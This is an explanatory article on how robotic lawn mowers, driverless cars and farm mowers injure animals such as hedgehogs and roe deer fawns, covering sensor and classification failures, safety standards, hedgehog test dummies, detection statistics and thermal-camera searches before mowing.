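# Incidental harm to animals from autonomous machines: design, oversight and ethics

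## What is incidental harm, and which machines cause it?

Autonomous machines sense their surroundings and move or act for a time without a person directing each action. They include robotic lawn mowers, driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and some farm machinery. They work on lawns, roads and fields where animals also live, and they injure and kill some of these animals during ordinary work. Researchers have only recently begun to study these injuries as a separate subject.

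Suppose a robotic mower leaves its charging station at dusk and mows a suburban lawn in strips, staying inside its boundary. Near the hedge, its blades cut a young hedgehog feeding in the grass. The mower then returns to recharge. The grass is the right height, the battery lasted and the log contains no fault, so the job went well by every measure the maker built into the machine.

Incidental harm is injury or death that a machine causes to an animal while doing its task, but that is no part of the task's purpose. It differs from harm caused by malfunction or misuse. In a malfunction, such as a cracked blade guard or a dead sensor, the machine has stopped working as its maker designed it, and a repair fixes the problem. In misuse, the operator (the person who sets up, supervises or runs the machine) does something the maker ruled out, such as taking the guard off. In practice, it can be hard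 to tell whether a machine has been misused. If a manual advises against mowing after dark in one sentence on page 40, it is debatable whether an owner who never read that far has misused the mower.

Some machines are designed to kill animals. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, mention traps that identify an animal's species and give lethal bait to "invasive" ones. Killing those animals is the trap's purpose, so their deaths are not incidental. But Coghlan et al. add that inaccurate recognition could also poison animals of protected species, and those deaths would be incidental. The same trap could therefore cause both kinds of harm, because whether an injury is incidental depends on how it relates to the machine's task.

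The definition excludes some things that would ordinarily count as harm. If a drone sends a herd of deer running but none of them is hurt, it has not caused incidental harm. The definition also covers machines that are not autonomous, such as ordinary cars and tractors, which have killed animals for as long as people have driven them. Autonomy changes when somebody can choose whether to avoid an animal. A driver who sees a toad on the road can decide then whether to brake. With a driverless car, engineers have largely made that decision months earlier, for every toad the car will ever meet, and they may have made it without considering toads.

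### How an autonomous machine works, and where an animal drops out

Most autonomous machines repeat the same four steps many times a second. They sense their surroundings with cameras, radar, laser scanners, ultrasonic sensors or a simple touch switch in the bumper. Software then classifies the readings into categories such as person, vehicle, kerb or open ground. To plan, the software compares the movements open to the machine and picks the one with the best score. The machine then acts through its motors, brakes and steering. Cheap machines skip steps. A mower with only a touch switch does almost no classifying, so it backs off and turns in the same way whether it has bumped into a flowerpot or a cat.

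This sequence can fail to protect an animal at four points. The sensors may not detect the animal. If they do, the software may not classify it as an animal. The planner may give it no weight even when it is classified correctly. Finally, the machine may be unable to avoid it in time, even if the planner does give it weight.

A failure to sense the animal is the simplest of these. A fawn lying in tall grass is invisible to a camera mounted above the grass, and a touch switch registers an animal only once the machine touches it. Better software does not help, because it has no readings to work on.

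Failures to classify are harder to see from outside. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, watched online videos of such encounters, many of them filmed in cars running Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. The in-car display showed one deer as a small bird and others as a large cat or a pedestrian. In two videos, the car hit a deer standing still at night. The display is imperfect evidence, though, because the driving software can evidently respond to things the display leaves out. In another video, a Tesla steered around a dead animal that never appeared on the screen.

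Part of the problem is how the software learns its categories. Developers train it on labelled pictures, and Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Speciesist bias in AI* that the choice of pictures shapes what it can recognise. Many vision systems start from ImageNet, a collection of millions of internet images sorted under nouns. They found that image recognition systems had learned from distorted depictions of particular species. Their main concern is farmed animals, and they did not test mowers or cars, but the same mechanism should apply to those machines. For example, people photograph hedgehogs in focus, from the front and in daylight, so a mower trained on such pictures may not recognise one from behind, in the dark and half under a leaf.

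Weight enters at the planning step. In a simple planner, each possible path gets a cost, and the machine takes the cheapest:

cost = (weight on delay × seconds lost) + (weight on animals × chance of hitting one)

If the weight on animals is zero, the car drives on as if the road were clear, even when it recognises every animal perfectly. Real planners have many more terms. Some newer driving software learns from examples how to turn camera images into steering, so no engineer writes such a weight, but the examples set one implicitly. A conservation scientist whom Tran and colleagues interviewed saw an advantage in explicit weights, because people can inspect a number in software in a way that they can't inspect a driver's habits. The same scientist also imagined a way to abuse this control, with a button that switches off animal avoidance so that deliveries arrive sooner.

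The last possible failure is that the machine cannot stop in time. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres a second. If it takes half a second to sense and compute, then brakes firmly, it needs roughly 21 metres to stop. It would hit a dog that runs out 10 metres ahead, although braking would still reduce the force of the impact. A mower moving at half a metre a second can stop rolling within centimetres, though its blades take longer to stop. Lack of time is therefore mostly a problem for road vehicles, and when a mower injures an animal, the cause is probably a failure at one of the earlier steps.

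The four are hard to tell apart after the event. In one case that Tran and colleagues took from Reddit, a car run by the robotaxi company Waymo killed a small dog that its system had detected. A company spokesperson said that the dog's path made it difficult to avoid, which would put the case at the last point. But neither the car nor its safety driver braked, and the car would also not have braked if its software gave the dog no weight. Only the company's internal data could show which explanation is correct. The same difficulty applies to a better-known case, in which a driverless taxi ran over a cat it had probably detected.

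### Missed detections and false alarms

Engineers use the term "missed detection" when a machine does not register an animal that is present. This can happen because the machine fails to sense the animal or fails to classify it correctly. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the machine registers an animal that is not there.

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. A detector typically scores how animal-like something looks, and a designer sets the threshold above which the machine reacts. Lowering the threshold catches more animals but also more clumps of leaves, and because animals are rare, most of the alarms are false. Say a mower's camera checks 10,000 patches of lawn in an evening and one of them holds a hedgehog. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the empty patches, it stops the mower about 100 times for nothing and at most once for the hedgehog.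 An owner who comes home to a half-mown lawn may well switch the feature off, leaving hedgehogs unprotected. A maker who foresees this will raise the threshold and accept more missed detections. How many more to accept depends partly on the sensors and partly on how much a hedgehog matters.

### What the designers wrote down, and who counts

Whether a machine causes incidental harm depends largely on its specification, the written statement of what it must do, what it must not do and which tests it must pass. The mower at dusk met its specification. If that document lists children's feet and garden hoses but no wildlife, nobody has to test for wildlife, and a mower that cuts hedgehogs passes.

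Safety engineers build specifications around hazards, which EU machinery law defines as potential sources of injury or damage to health. A spinning blade is clearly a hazard, but the definition leaves open whose injury or health counts. A designer who reads it with only people in mind can address every hazard on the list without considering animals.

Whether that is a mistake depends on moral standing, also called moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral standing if it matters to some degree for its own sake. If an animal has it, there is at least some moral reason to avoid the animal's suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. Having moral standing does not make an animal a person's equal, and many philosophers hold that standing comes in degrees.

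The phrase "for its own sake" matters because machines can protect animals for other reasons. Volvo's Large Animal Detection System, which Tran and colleagues describe, uses radar and machine learning to respond to animals according to their size, distance and movement. A moose that comes through a windscreen can kill the people behind it, so a carmaker has reason to avoid moose even if it cares nothing for them. Hitting a hedgehog puts nobody in the car at risk, so concern for passengers gives a carmaker no reason to avoid one. Small animals are therefore the test of whether a design gives animals any standing.

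Machine ethics studies how to make the behaviour of machines themselves ethically acceptable, as opposed to the behaviour of the people who use them. In the article *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) described the field's aims in terms of behaviour toward human users "and perhaps other machines as well", but did not mention animals. In the introduction to a later book of the same name, they remark that designers do not always see that the task they give a machine has ethical import. Cutting grass is an example of such a task.

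### What researchers have collected so far

Tran and colleagues conducted the widest survey of animals' encounters with autonomous machines. They searched two academic databases, screened out nearly all of the 933 different papers they found, and added a few from reference lists, which left 45. They then searched YouTube and Reddit for encounters that no academic had written up, and kept 39 videos and 11 discussions. Finally, they interviewed 8 experts, including a veterinarian, a conservation scientist and several robotics researchers.

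They sorted their findings into five areas of concern. Physical impact covers collisions and failures to detect animals, and includes incidental harm. Behavioural effects include fear, stress and avoidance. They cite a survey of 212 dog owners in which 61 percent of the dogs reacted neutrally on first meeting a delivery robot, 8 percent avoided it and 9 percent reacted aggressively. Accessibility concerns arise mainly with guide dogs, which can end up in a standoff with a delivery robot on a narrow pavement. The fourth area, ethics and regulations, includes the question of whose life a car should prioritise in an unavoidable crash. The last, urban disturbance, covers indirect problems for people, such as a frightened dog blocking a footpath.

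Of the 45 papers, 15 dealt with road vehicles, 15 with drones and similar flying machines, and only 2 with robotic mowers. The low count for mowers does not show that they are harmless, or even that they are little studied. Tran and colleagues searched for papers on self-driving cars, autonomous vehicles, delivery robots and drones, and used no search term for mowers or farm machines. They also excluded purely technical papers, such as those on detection algorithms, and papers on drones for wildlife monitoring, conservation or smart farming. These exclusions would rule out much of the engineering work on keeping machines away from animals. The machine types they list include no tractors or harvesters. They acknowledge that the online material is also skewed, because people upload what is unusual or striking. It includes bears and alligators but no hedgehogs.

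Tran and colleagues mistake a piece of speculative fiction for a real law. Their review cites, as an encouraging sign, a European Union "Green Smart Directive" that it says has led makers to program robotic mowers to take more care around animals and insects. The源 source, *European Union's Green Smart Directive* (2022), imagines the EU passing such a law in 2026, and Hassenzahl, Dörrenbächer and colleagues labelled it "Critical Fiction". Without the directive, the review's discussion offers only one precedent for building animal welfare into rules for autonomous machines, which is wildlife protection law as it applies to drones.

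Only nine of the 45 papers in the review were empirical studies of animals and these machines. In the other 36, animals came up in debates about ethics, policy or design, sometimes only in passing. Most of the nine were about dogs' reactions, guide dogs and their handlers, or wildlife disturbed by drones. None examined an autonomous car striking an animal. Going by Tran and colleagues' descriptions, only one directly tested what a machine does to an animal's body, by running 18 robotic mowers at dead hedgehogs.

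## What happens when a robotic mower meets a hedgehog?

Sophie Lund Rasmussen, a biologist at Oxford, and her colleagues ran the test with dead hedgehogs. A carcass is a better stand-in for a live hedgehog than for most other species, because a frightened hedgehog stops, rolls up and relies on its spines, while a cat or rabbit runs from a mower. The match isn't perfect, since a dead hedgehog can't pull itself into a tight ball, but in both cases the mower meets a low, soft body that stays where it is.

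Mowers and hedgehogs meet because they now use the same lawns at the same hours. According to *Igelschutz* (2026), a press release from the German city of Aachen, the open countryside often lacks the hedges and scrub where hedgehogs sleep by day and raise their young, so many have moved into parks, cemeteries and private gardens. They feed at night. Robotic mowers are quiet, and many owners run them at dusk or after dark, when there is usually nobody in the garden to step in. According to DW's *Hedgehogs threatened by robot mowers, German activists warn* (2024), they were the only lawn mowers that people in Germany could legally run at night or on Sundays. Some towns have since banned night mowing.

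### From the first sensor to the blades

Some robotic mowers have a sensor that detects obstacles at a distance, but it may miss something as low as a curled-up hedgehog. Belrobotics, a mower maker, states that its sonar registers people, animals and objects only if they are at least 50 cm high and 10 cm across, and no hedgehog is that tall. The European safety standard for robotic mowers has a similar gap. Under a 2021 amendment, SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), a maker who relies on such a sensor to slow the mower before impact must show that it responds to an upright rigid cylinder 7 cm wide and 40 cm high. A sensor that passes may well detect lower things too, but the test does not require it.

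A camera can in principle detect a hedgehog, because detection by camera depends less on the animal's height. But it still has to pick out a motionless brown shape in poor light.

If the distance sensors miss the animal, the bumper is the next safeguard. On one AL-KO mower, the top part of the deck shifts slightly when the mower runs into something, and the shift trips a sensor. This works well against a tree, but a hedgehog offers much less resistance. An adult weighs roughly a kilogram, so a push of at most about 10 newtons is enough to slide it along the grass, and a young one slides with a fraction of that. If tripping the sensor takes more force than the animal can resist, the mower shoves the hedgehog along or rides up over it without detecting the collision.

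The standard limits how hard a mower may press against an obstacle to 260 newtons in the first half-second and 130 newtons after that. These limits were chosen with people in mind, and a mower could stay far below them and still push a hedgehog aside without detecting it. Some bumpers are probably much more sensitive than the limits require. Belrobotics says that its own reacts to very slight contact.

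A hedgehog that trips the bumper is much better off. The standard requires the mower to stop moving forward before its blades can reach the point where its front edge touched the obstacle, and then to drive off in another direction. If the blades start 20 cm behind the front edge and the mower travels at half a metre a second, it has 0.4 seconds to stop. The rules for what happens after detection are therefore fairly strict, and the weak point is that the mower may not detect the hedgehog at all.

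Safety tests for children give some idea of what can pass through the gap under a mower's deck. *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»* (Jungfer, 2022) describes how the German organisation tested several mowers with models of a child's foot and arm. None of the mowers injured the foot, because the sensors stopped the blades in time, but almost all of them cut the arm, a wooden stick 4 cm thick. The one mower that did not cut the arm was mediocre at cutting grass. A small hedgehog is thicker and much softer than the stick, so the comparison is loose, but the test shows that even mowers that stopped for the foot could still cut something lower.

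A larger animal may lift the mower passing over it, which trips another sensor. The standard then requires the blades to stop within two seconds. That is quick enough to protect someone who picks the mower up by its handle, but slow for an animal already underneath, because the disc may be spinning at, say, 2,400 turns a minute, or 40 a second, when the sensor trips.

The harm the blades then do depends on their design. Many mowers have small blades screwed loosely to a disc, so that they swing back when they hit something solid. Others have large fixed blades, which Jungfer describes as more dangerous to hedgehogs. Belrobotics says any injury from its retracting blades will be a cut, not a severed limb. But even a small cut can be serious for a hedgehog because it can become badly infected, as twelve German animal welfare and conservation groups warned in an open letter described in Deutscher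 Tierschutzbund's *Associations call for a ban on night-time driving for robot mowers*.

### Why small hedgehogs fare worst

Rasmussen's experiments support much of this. Tran and colleagues report that many of the mowers failed to detect the hedgehogs and did significant physical damage, especially to small or juvenile animals. Jungfer similarly reports that larger and heavier hedgehogs are in less danger. Above a certain size, the animal often doesn't fit within reach of the blades, and the mower detects the resistance and turns away or stops its blades.

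A hedgehog's size matters at nearly every stage of the encounter. A young hedgehog is less visible to a camera, pushes back less against a bumper, fits more easily under the deck and is less likely to lift it. A mower that is safe around adults may therefore be dangerous to their young, and a test that used only adults would not reveal this.

The experiments show what happens once a mower reaches a hedgehog, but not how often that happens in gardens. They also used the mowers available at the time. Jungfer noted in 2022 that the research offered no evidence that the camera systems then on sale worked, though newer cameras may do better.

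Some design features already help. Husqvarna's *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety* cites researchers' finding that pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive significantly raise a mower's "safety index". Husqvarna has an interest in this finding because it sells mowers with various combinations of these features, and it doesn't say how large the improvement was or whether it held for young animals. To protect juveniles in particular, the company points to the camera it launched in 2026 and a setting that parks the mower from sunset to sunrise, but does not mention the blades.

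Husqvarna also describes a simpler precaution for animals that shelter under a parked mower. The blades don't start until the mower has been driving away from its charging station for five seconds. Husqvarna says this gives the animal time to leave, but it should work just as well for a hedgehog that stays put, because the mower will have moved away from it before the blades start.

### What 370 injured hedgehogs can tell us

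The best-known figure on injuries in real gardens comes from the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research in Berlin. Of 370 hedgehogs examined with mower cuts, almost half died or had to be put down, according to DW. This is good evidence that mowers injure hedgehogs outside the laboratory and that many of the injuries are severe. It can't be used to work out how dangerous a mower is or how fast mowers are reducing the hedgehog population.

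Rescue centres count only the hedgehogs that somebody finds and brings in. Their records leave out those that die under a hedge and those that heal on their own. Both omissions could be large, and they distort the death rate in opposite directions.

Suppose mowers cut 1,000 hedgehogs in some area, and people bring 370 of them to a rescue centre, where 180 die. The death rate for all 1,000 is 68 percent if 500 of the other 630 die unseen and 130 recover, but 31 percent if 500 recover and 130 die. The rescue centre's count is the same in both cases. Injured hedgehogs often turn up late, if at all, so neither case is far-fetched.

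To calculate an injury rate per mower, researchers would need to know how many mowers were running nearby, for how many hours, and how many hedgehogs they met without hurting them. They would also need to know which machine caused each wound. Unless someone saw the collision, an examiner has to infer this from the wound, and string trimmers and ordinary mowers injure hedgehogs too.

The effect on the population is even harder to work out. According to Swissinfo's *Alcaldes alemanes piden prohibir uso de robots cortacésped de noche*, the institute has linked the growing use of robotic mowers to a rise in the number of injured hedgehogs reaching care centres, and it regards this as a conservation problem for a species already in decline. The worry is reasonable, but arrivals could also rise because more people have heard about the problem and are checking their lawns. Even with a reliable count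 of deaths, we would need to know the size of the population and how many of those hedgehogs would have died that year anyway, on a road or over the winter. These uncertainties don't imply that the harm is small, only that the count can't establish its size.

### Dummies and certificates

Rasmussen and her colleagues have proposed a standard mower crash test that uses hedgehog dummies instead of carcasses. Carcasses decay and vary in size, and laboratories have to wait for hedgehogs to die of other causes. A manufacturer can also dispute a bad result by blaming the carcass. With identical dummies, two laboratories could test the same mower and expect the same result.

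The dummy would have to be hard for a mower to detect in the same ways a hedgehog is. The cylinder in the European standard is a demanding target in some respects, because it must match the background in colour and be no warmer than the air around it, but it is rigid and 40 cm tall. A hedgehog dummy would need to be low, soft and light enough for a mower to push, and at least one version would need to be the size of a juvenile. It would also need to be warm if the mower has a heat sensor. If the mower has a camera, the dummy must look like a hedgehog, or the test will measure only what happens when the camera fails.

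The test could then support a certification scheme, with a label for mowers that pass. Buyers could use the label to compare how safe models are for hedgehogs, which they largely can't do now. In the Stiftung Warentest comparison, safety counted for ten percent of the overall score, and most of the safety testing concerned people. A label would also reward cheap mechanical improvements that don't sound impressive in an advertisement, such as a lower deck edge or a lighter bumper.

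Makers may design for the dummy. A company could train its camera on pictures of the official dummy and pass the test easily, while its mowers kept failing to detect real hedgehogs. Testers could vary the dummy's covering and position without notice, or cover the camera and require the mower to pass on its bumper and blades alone. The second option seems fairer to animals, because cameras get dirty, but it would be stricter on makers who have put most of their money into the camera.

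### Cameras, lidar and the 95 percent figure

Manufacturers have mostly focused on detecting the animal early. Husqvarna's *We have given lawn care a new set of eyes* describes a camera with infrared lighting that is meant to help its top models detect and avoid nocturnal animals. Husqvarna gives no test results for it. Segway Navimow's system reached 95 percent "avoidance accuracy" for hedgehogs and more than 85 percent for cats and dogs in internal testing, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026).

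The system combines a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and, on some models, similar depth sensors. It detects animals within 5 metres, plans a new route within 10 milliseconds and keeps at least a metre away. A mower moving at half a metre a second takes ten seconds to cover 5 metres, so avoiding a hedgehog depends on recognising it at some point in those ten seconds, much more than on how quickly the system plans a route.

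There are reasons to take Navimow's effort seriously. The company acknowledges that it lacked extensive real data on hedgehogs, and explains elsewhere that it filled the gap with AI-generated images that varied the animal's posture, distance and angle. This is a sensible response to the shortage of pictures taken from a mower's height, but its success depends on how closely the generated hedgehogs resemble real ones, which only tests with real animals or good dummies can settle. Navimow also says that it ran thousands of tests on lawns. However, it promises "zero harm" to pets and wildlife, which its own 95 percent figure contradicts.

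The figure is hard to interpret because Navimow's announcement doesn't define "accuracy". Navimow probably means that the mower avoided 95 percent of the hedgehogs it approached. In machine learning, however, "accuracy" often means the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions about empty lawn. By that measure, a detector that never reports a hedgehog is 95 percent accurate if 50 pictures in 1,000 contain one.

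Even on that reading, the result depends on which hedgehogs were used. A large adult walking across short grass is a much easier case than a curled juvenile in long grass. It would help to have separate results for each size and posture, and to know whether Navimow used live animals, carcasses or models. Oddly, the score was higher for hedgehogs than for cats and dogs, which are bigger and far easier to find pictures of. Perhaps a still animal is simpler to steer around than a moving one, or perhaps the hedgehog trials were easier.

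Navimow's mowers run only in daylight by default, when few hedgehogs are about, and this setting may protect more hedgehogs than the camera does. The camera matters most when an owner lets the mower run after dark, so its night-time test result is the most relevant one. The city of Aachen stated in August 2026 that existing systems still do not detect hedgehogs reliably, citing studies it did not name. Those studies may have covered other or older models, so the statement does not refute Navimow's figure.

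The percentage is more reliable when it comes from more trials. If the mower avoided 19 hedgehogs out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to almost 100 percent. If it avoided 950 out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 93 to 96 percent. Neither range accounts for differences between a test lawn and a real garden.

The rate of false alarms also matters, and it tends to rise with the avoidance rate. If the mower stays a metre away from anything it identifies as a hedgehog, each false alarm leaves about 3 square metres of grass uncut.

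Even if a mower detects a hedgehog in 95 percent of encounters, the risk of a miss adds up for an animal that visits the same lawn all summer. If each encounter carried an independent 5 percent chance of a miss, a hedgehog would have slightly worse than even odds of getting through 14 encounters without one. A miss does not always cause an injury, because the bumper may still work. However, the misses are unlikely to be independent and will probably involve mostly small hedgehogs, which the bumper is also least likely to detect.

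## Can sensors stop farm machines from killing animals hidden in the crop?

When something large approaches, a roe deer fawn in a hay meadow presses itself to the ground and stays there, much as a hedgehog does on a lawn. A farm mower is far bigger and faster than a lawn robot and has no bumper for the fawn to trip. Most farm mowers still have a driver and are not autonomous, but the driver often can't prevent the harm because the grass hides the animal. In a BBC Wildlife article on Magzter, a farmer recalls that his father killed a fawn he hadn't noticed after rain had pressed the grass down.

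### Why the animals don't run

Fawns hide for their first month or two and lie motionless as a defence against foxes, according to Baur, Kauffert and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial scaling in bed‐site selection by roe deer fawns*. A fawn that drinks only milk has almost no scent, and Thurner, Mikschl and colleagues (2020), in *Methoden zur Reduktion von Mähtod bei Wildtieren am Beispiel von Rehkitzen*, cite an account of experienced hunting dogs passing within about a metre of a week-old fawn without finding it. But hiding doesn't protect a fawn from a mower, which cuts the whole meadow. Leverets (young hares) also lie low, and a partridge hen stays on her eggs.

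Roe deer fawns develop the urge to flee slowly. Jarnemo (2002), in *Roe deer Capreolus capreolus fawns and mowing*, reports that they start to run from an approaching person at about 10 days old. At 20 days roughly a quarter of them run, and at 30 days about half. Even then they wait until the person is on average 2 metres away, a distance that a mower travelling at 15 km/h covers in about half a second.

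Farmers also tend to mow around the time fawns are born. In Bavaria the average birth date is 15 May, and farmers usually make the first cut for silage (fermented grass for cattle) between 10 and 20 May. The dates overlap because a doe needs protein-rich plants while she is producing milk, and farmers want to cut the grass when it is most nutritious.

Larger and faster machines have made it more dangerous for animals to hide in the crop. By 2012, mowers were working at more than 15 km/h and cutting strips more than 14 metres wide (Steen, Villa-Henriksen and colleagues, *Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras*, 2012). At that speed and width, a mower clears 21 hectares an hour, or about 30 football pitches. An animal in the middle of the strip has to run 7 metres sideways to escape, and even adult foxes and deer sometimes fail. *Wildtierschutz bei der Mahd*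 (Kinser, Ganteför and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the German Wildlife Foundation, gives maximums of 20 km/h and 15 metres.

Farmers have a practical reason to prevent these deaths, besides the distress of finding a mutilated fawn. A carcass baled into silage can produce botulinum toxin, which kills cattle. Thurner and colleagues cite a case in which a dead cat in the silage led to the deaths of 427 of 441 dairy cows. People therefore have more to lose when a farm machine hits a fawn than when a lawn mower hits a hedgehog, just as they do when a car hits a moose.

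### How many die

The most widely repeated estimate is that mowing killed 84,000 roe deer fawns a year in Germany. It comes from a 1979 article by L. Kittler, based on a survey of the 1976/77 hunting year in North Rhine-Westphalia. Later papers differ on the area it covers. Jarnemo gives it as West Germany, while Cukor, Matějka Košinová and colleagues (2025), in *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer*, give it as "Westphalia".

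Kittler's estimate of 84,000 fawns almost certainly covers all of West Germany. It equalled 14.5 percent of the annual hunting bag, the official count of roe deer that hunters shot or found dead, so the whole bag was about 84,000 ÷ 0.145, or 579,000 animals. North Rhine-Westphalia's roe deer bag in 2022/23 was only 125,265, according to the state ministry's hunting statistics (MLV NRW, *Jagdstrecke 2022/2023 in Nordrhein-Westfalen*, 2024). Kittler presumably scaled up his estimate from the one state he surveyed, so the national figure would be wrong if that state's meadows or deer were unusual.

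The 14.5 percent figure compares the number of dead fawns with the hunting bag. Cukor and colleagues present it as the share of fawns that mowers kill, but it doesn't directly measure that share because it isn't based on the number of fawns born.

The estimate is also almost fifty years old. Since then, mowers have become wider and faster, but more people search meadows before mowing. Magzter's article gives the German Wildlife Foundation's current estimate as 50,000 to 100,000 deer a year, a range that includes the old figure. Kinser and colleagues think the old estimate is on the low side, given how many fawns search teams now find. They may be right, but search teams probably go first to meadows where they expect fawns, which would make the average look too high.

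Fawns get most of the attention, but they were not the most numerous victims in Kittler's survey. Steen and colleagues list his other estimates, which include 153,000 hares, 249,000 pheasants and 69,000 grey partridges.

Jarnemo measured the risk to individual fawns on a Swedish dairy farm between 1997 and 1999. He fitted 54 fawns with radio transmitters and located them just before each mowing. If a fawn was lying in the field to be cut, he carried it out or chased it into the forest, and counted it as one that the mower would have killed. By this measure, mowing would have killed 8 of 18 fawns in the first year, 5 of 20 in the second and 4 of 16 in the third, or between 25 and 44 percent each year.

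Only two of those fawns died under a mower, both because nobody had told Jarnemo that mowing was about to start. Some of the other 15 might have escaped. Jarnemo also found most of his fawns by watching does in open farmland, which overrepresents families that use hay fields, so he acknowledges that the estimate may be too high. The numbers are also small, and in the third year one fawn more or less would have changed the result by 6 percentage points.

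As with hedgehogs, the effect on the population is uncertain. Foxes killed 28 of the 54 fawns, so a fawn saved from the mower may still be killed by a fox later. Evidence on hares is also mixed. Steen and colleagues cite estimates that mowing kills 17 to 44 percent of young hares in grass and forage fields but only 2 to 4 percent in cereals. They also cite a Danish thesis that found no effect on the number of young hares.

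### One rabbit and one chicken

Steen and colleagues tested whether a heat-sensing camera on a tractor could find animals that the driver can't see. On a partly sunny day in June 2011, they drove a tractor at different speeds towards a caged rabbit and a caged chicken in uncut grass in western Denmark. The rabbit stood in for a young hare and the chicken for a partridge or pheasant. The chicken was the harder test because its feathers keep heat in, so its surface stays close to the temperature of its surroundings.

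A thermal camera records heat radiation, so a warm animal normally appears as a bright spot against darker grass. But the sun warms some patches of grass until they appear almost as bright as the animal. The software dealt with this problem in three steps.

First, it applied a Laplacian of Gaussian (or "Mexican hat") filter, which recalculates each pixel by giving positive weight to the centre and negative weight to a ring around it. In the middle of a broad, sunlit patch, the centre and the ring are equally warm and largely cancel out. A chicken is a small warm spot with cooler grass around it, so it stays bright.

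The software then counted a spot as an animal if it was brighter than a threshold, which was adjusted from frame to frame because a fixed one would fail as the meadow warmed up during the day. The program compared the brightest pixel in each new frame with the average of the brightest pixels in earlier frames (ten in the test). A sudden jump suggested that an animal had come into view, and the program set the threshold relative to the new maximum so that only the brightest area passed. When the maximum dropped again, the program set the threshold above everything in the frame, so an empty meadow produced no detections.

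Last, the program accepted an animal only if it appeared in roughly the same place in three consecutive frames. This removes momentary flickers but keeps real animals, which can't move far between frames. It also delays detection, and at 15 km/h the rabbit was in view for only 5 frames, compared with 22 at 4 km/h, so at the higher speed the wait took more than half of the sighting.

The program detected the rabbit in 21 of the 22 frames at 4 km/h and in all 5 at 15 km/h. It detected the chicken in 20 of 21 frames at 5 km/h and 6 of 7 at 15 km/h, with one false alarm. In dense grass at 5 km/h, it detected the chicken in only 4 of 15 frames, when the bird was already very close to the camera. Steen and colleagues concluded that the thickness of the grass matters more than the speed of the tractor.

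These results are encouraging but show less than the percentages suggest. The score of five frames out of five comes from the camera passing one rabbit once. The whole test was eight passes on one day, on the same track, with two animals whose cages may have kept some of the grass off them. The researchers analysed recorded video, so no alarm ever had to stop a mower. A count of frames also doesn't show how far away the animal was when it was first detected, which matters most to the animal. The camera eventually detected the chicken in dense grass, but probably too late.

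### Just over a second to react

The camera was about 5 metres from the grass it was filming. At 15 km/h, a tractor travels 4.17 metres a second, so 5 metres of warning gives

5 ÷ 4.17 = 1.2 seconds

before the machine reaches the animal. At 20 km/h, it gives 0.9 seconds.

A driver can't stop a tractor in that time, because he needs 6.4 metres and has only 5. The tractor rolls 4.2 metres if he takes a second to react to the alarm, and another 2.2 metres if he then brakes fairly hard, at 4 metres per second squared.

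Lifting the mower is quicker than stopping the tractor. Sensosafe, a system from the Austrian farm machinery maker Pöttinger, uses a bar of optical sensors in front of the mower. World Agritech's *Pöttinger Sensosafe technology protects animals* reports that the sensors react in 0.04 seconds and a front mower lifts in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At 15 km/h, the tractor would travel between 1.4 and 2.3 metres in that time, so the mower could lift before reaching the animal if the bar is far enough ahead. However, World Agritech gives about 10 km/h as a realistic working speed, and a farmer who normally mows at 15 km/h would mow a third less in the same time. Even after the mower lifts, the driver has to stop before the tractor's wheels reach the fawn.

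Width is the other difficulty. The strip of ground that a camera covers depends on its distance and its angle of view:

width = 2 × distance × tan(angle ÷ 2)

At a distance of 4.75 metres and with a 25-degree angle of view, the Danish camera covered a width of 2.1 metres. A 14-metre mower would need seven such cameras, with neighbouring views overlapping by only about 12 centimetres. A wider lens would reduce the number of cameras but spread the same pixels over more ground, so each animal would appear smaller. Mounting the camera higher also widens the view, and Steen and colleagues expected it to help in dense grass, because fewer stems block a camera that looks straight down.

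Other researchers were more pessimistic about putting cameras on the machine. *Automated Detection and Recognition of Wildlife Using Thermal Cameras* (Christiansen, Steen and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier work which concluded that speed and vibration spoil the images too much. Kinser and colleagues write that on warm, sunny days, molehills and large stones quite often trigger false alarms from the heat sensors on prototype mowers.

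Sensosafe avoids this problem by using its own light source instead of heat. Pöttinger promises in *Assistance system for detecting animals* that it will work "around the clock in any operating conditions". Light still has to get through the grass to reach the animal, so the promise is hard to believe for a dense crop. Thurner and colleagues reported in 2020 that the system had won a prize at the 2017 Agritechnica trade fair but was not ready for sale, and that nobody was developing it further. Pöttinger's website nevertheless presents it as a product, so the company may have resumed work on it.

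Someone also has to deal with the animal. Pöttinger's *SENSOSAFE* describes a version for rear mowers that lets the driver either stop, climb out and carry the fawn away, or lift the mower and leave a small area uncut. *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns* (Cukor, Bartoška and colleagues, 2019) gives these interruptions as one reason why thermal cameras on mowers had not spread by 2019. Farmers have few dry days for haymaking and don't want to spend that time moving fawns.

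A tractor without a driver could lift its mower just as quickly, but nobody would be there to move the fawn. Safety research on such tractors has other priorities. MIRMI's *ICRA 2025*, a news item from a robotics institute in Munich, describes a model that checks whether an autonomous tractor's camera images are good enough for detecting objects. The item's example of what the tractor must recognise is unexpected people. The model identified image problems with about 98 percent accuracy in hazardous scenarios the researchers had defined in advance. This check is useful because a dirty lens could hide a person, but it doesn't protect the fawn, since a sharp picture of a meadow may show no trace of an animal under the grass.

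### Searching from the air before mowing

The 1.2 seconds no longer matter if people search the meadow before the mower arrives. A drone with a thermal camera flies over early in the morning, the pilot marks each warm spot, and helpers carry the fawns away or put them under a box until the mowing is over.

The camera is much further from the animal than it would be on a tractor, so the question is whether a fawn still shows up. In their 2025 study, Cukor and colleagues flew at 40 metres with a camera of 640 by 512 pixels, which covered an area of 36.8 by 29.4 metres. Each pixel therefore represented about 5.75 centimetres of ground. A curled-up fawn is about 20 centimetres across, so it spanned

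20 ÷ 5.75 = 3.5 pixels.

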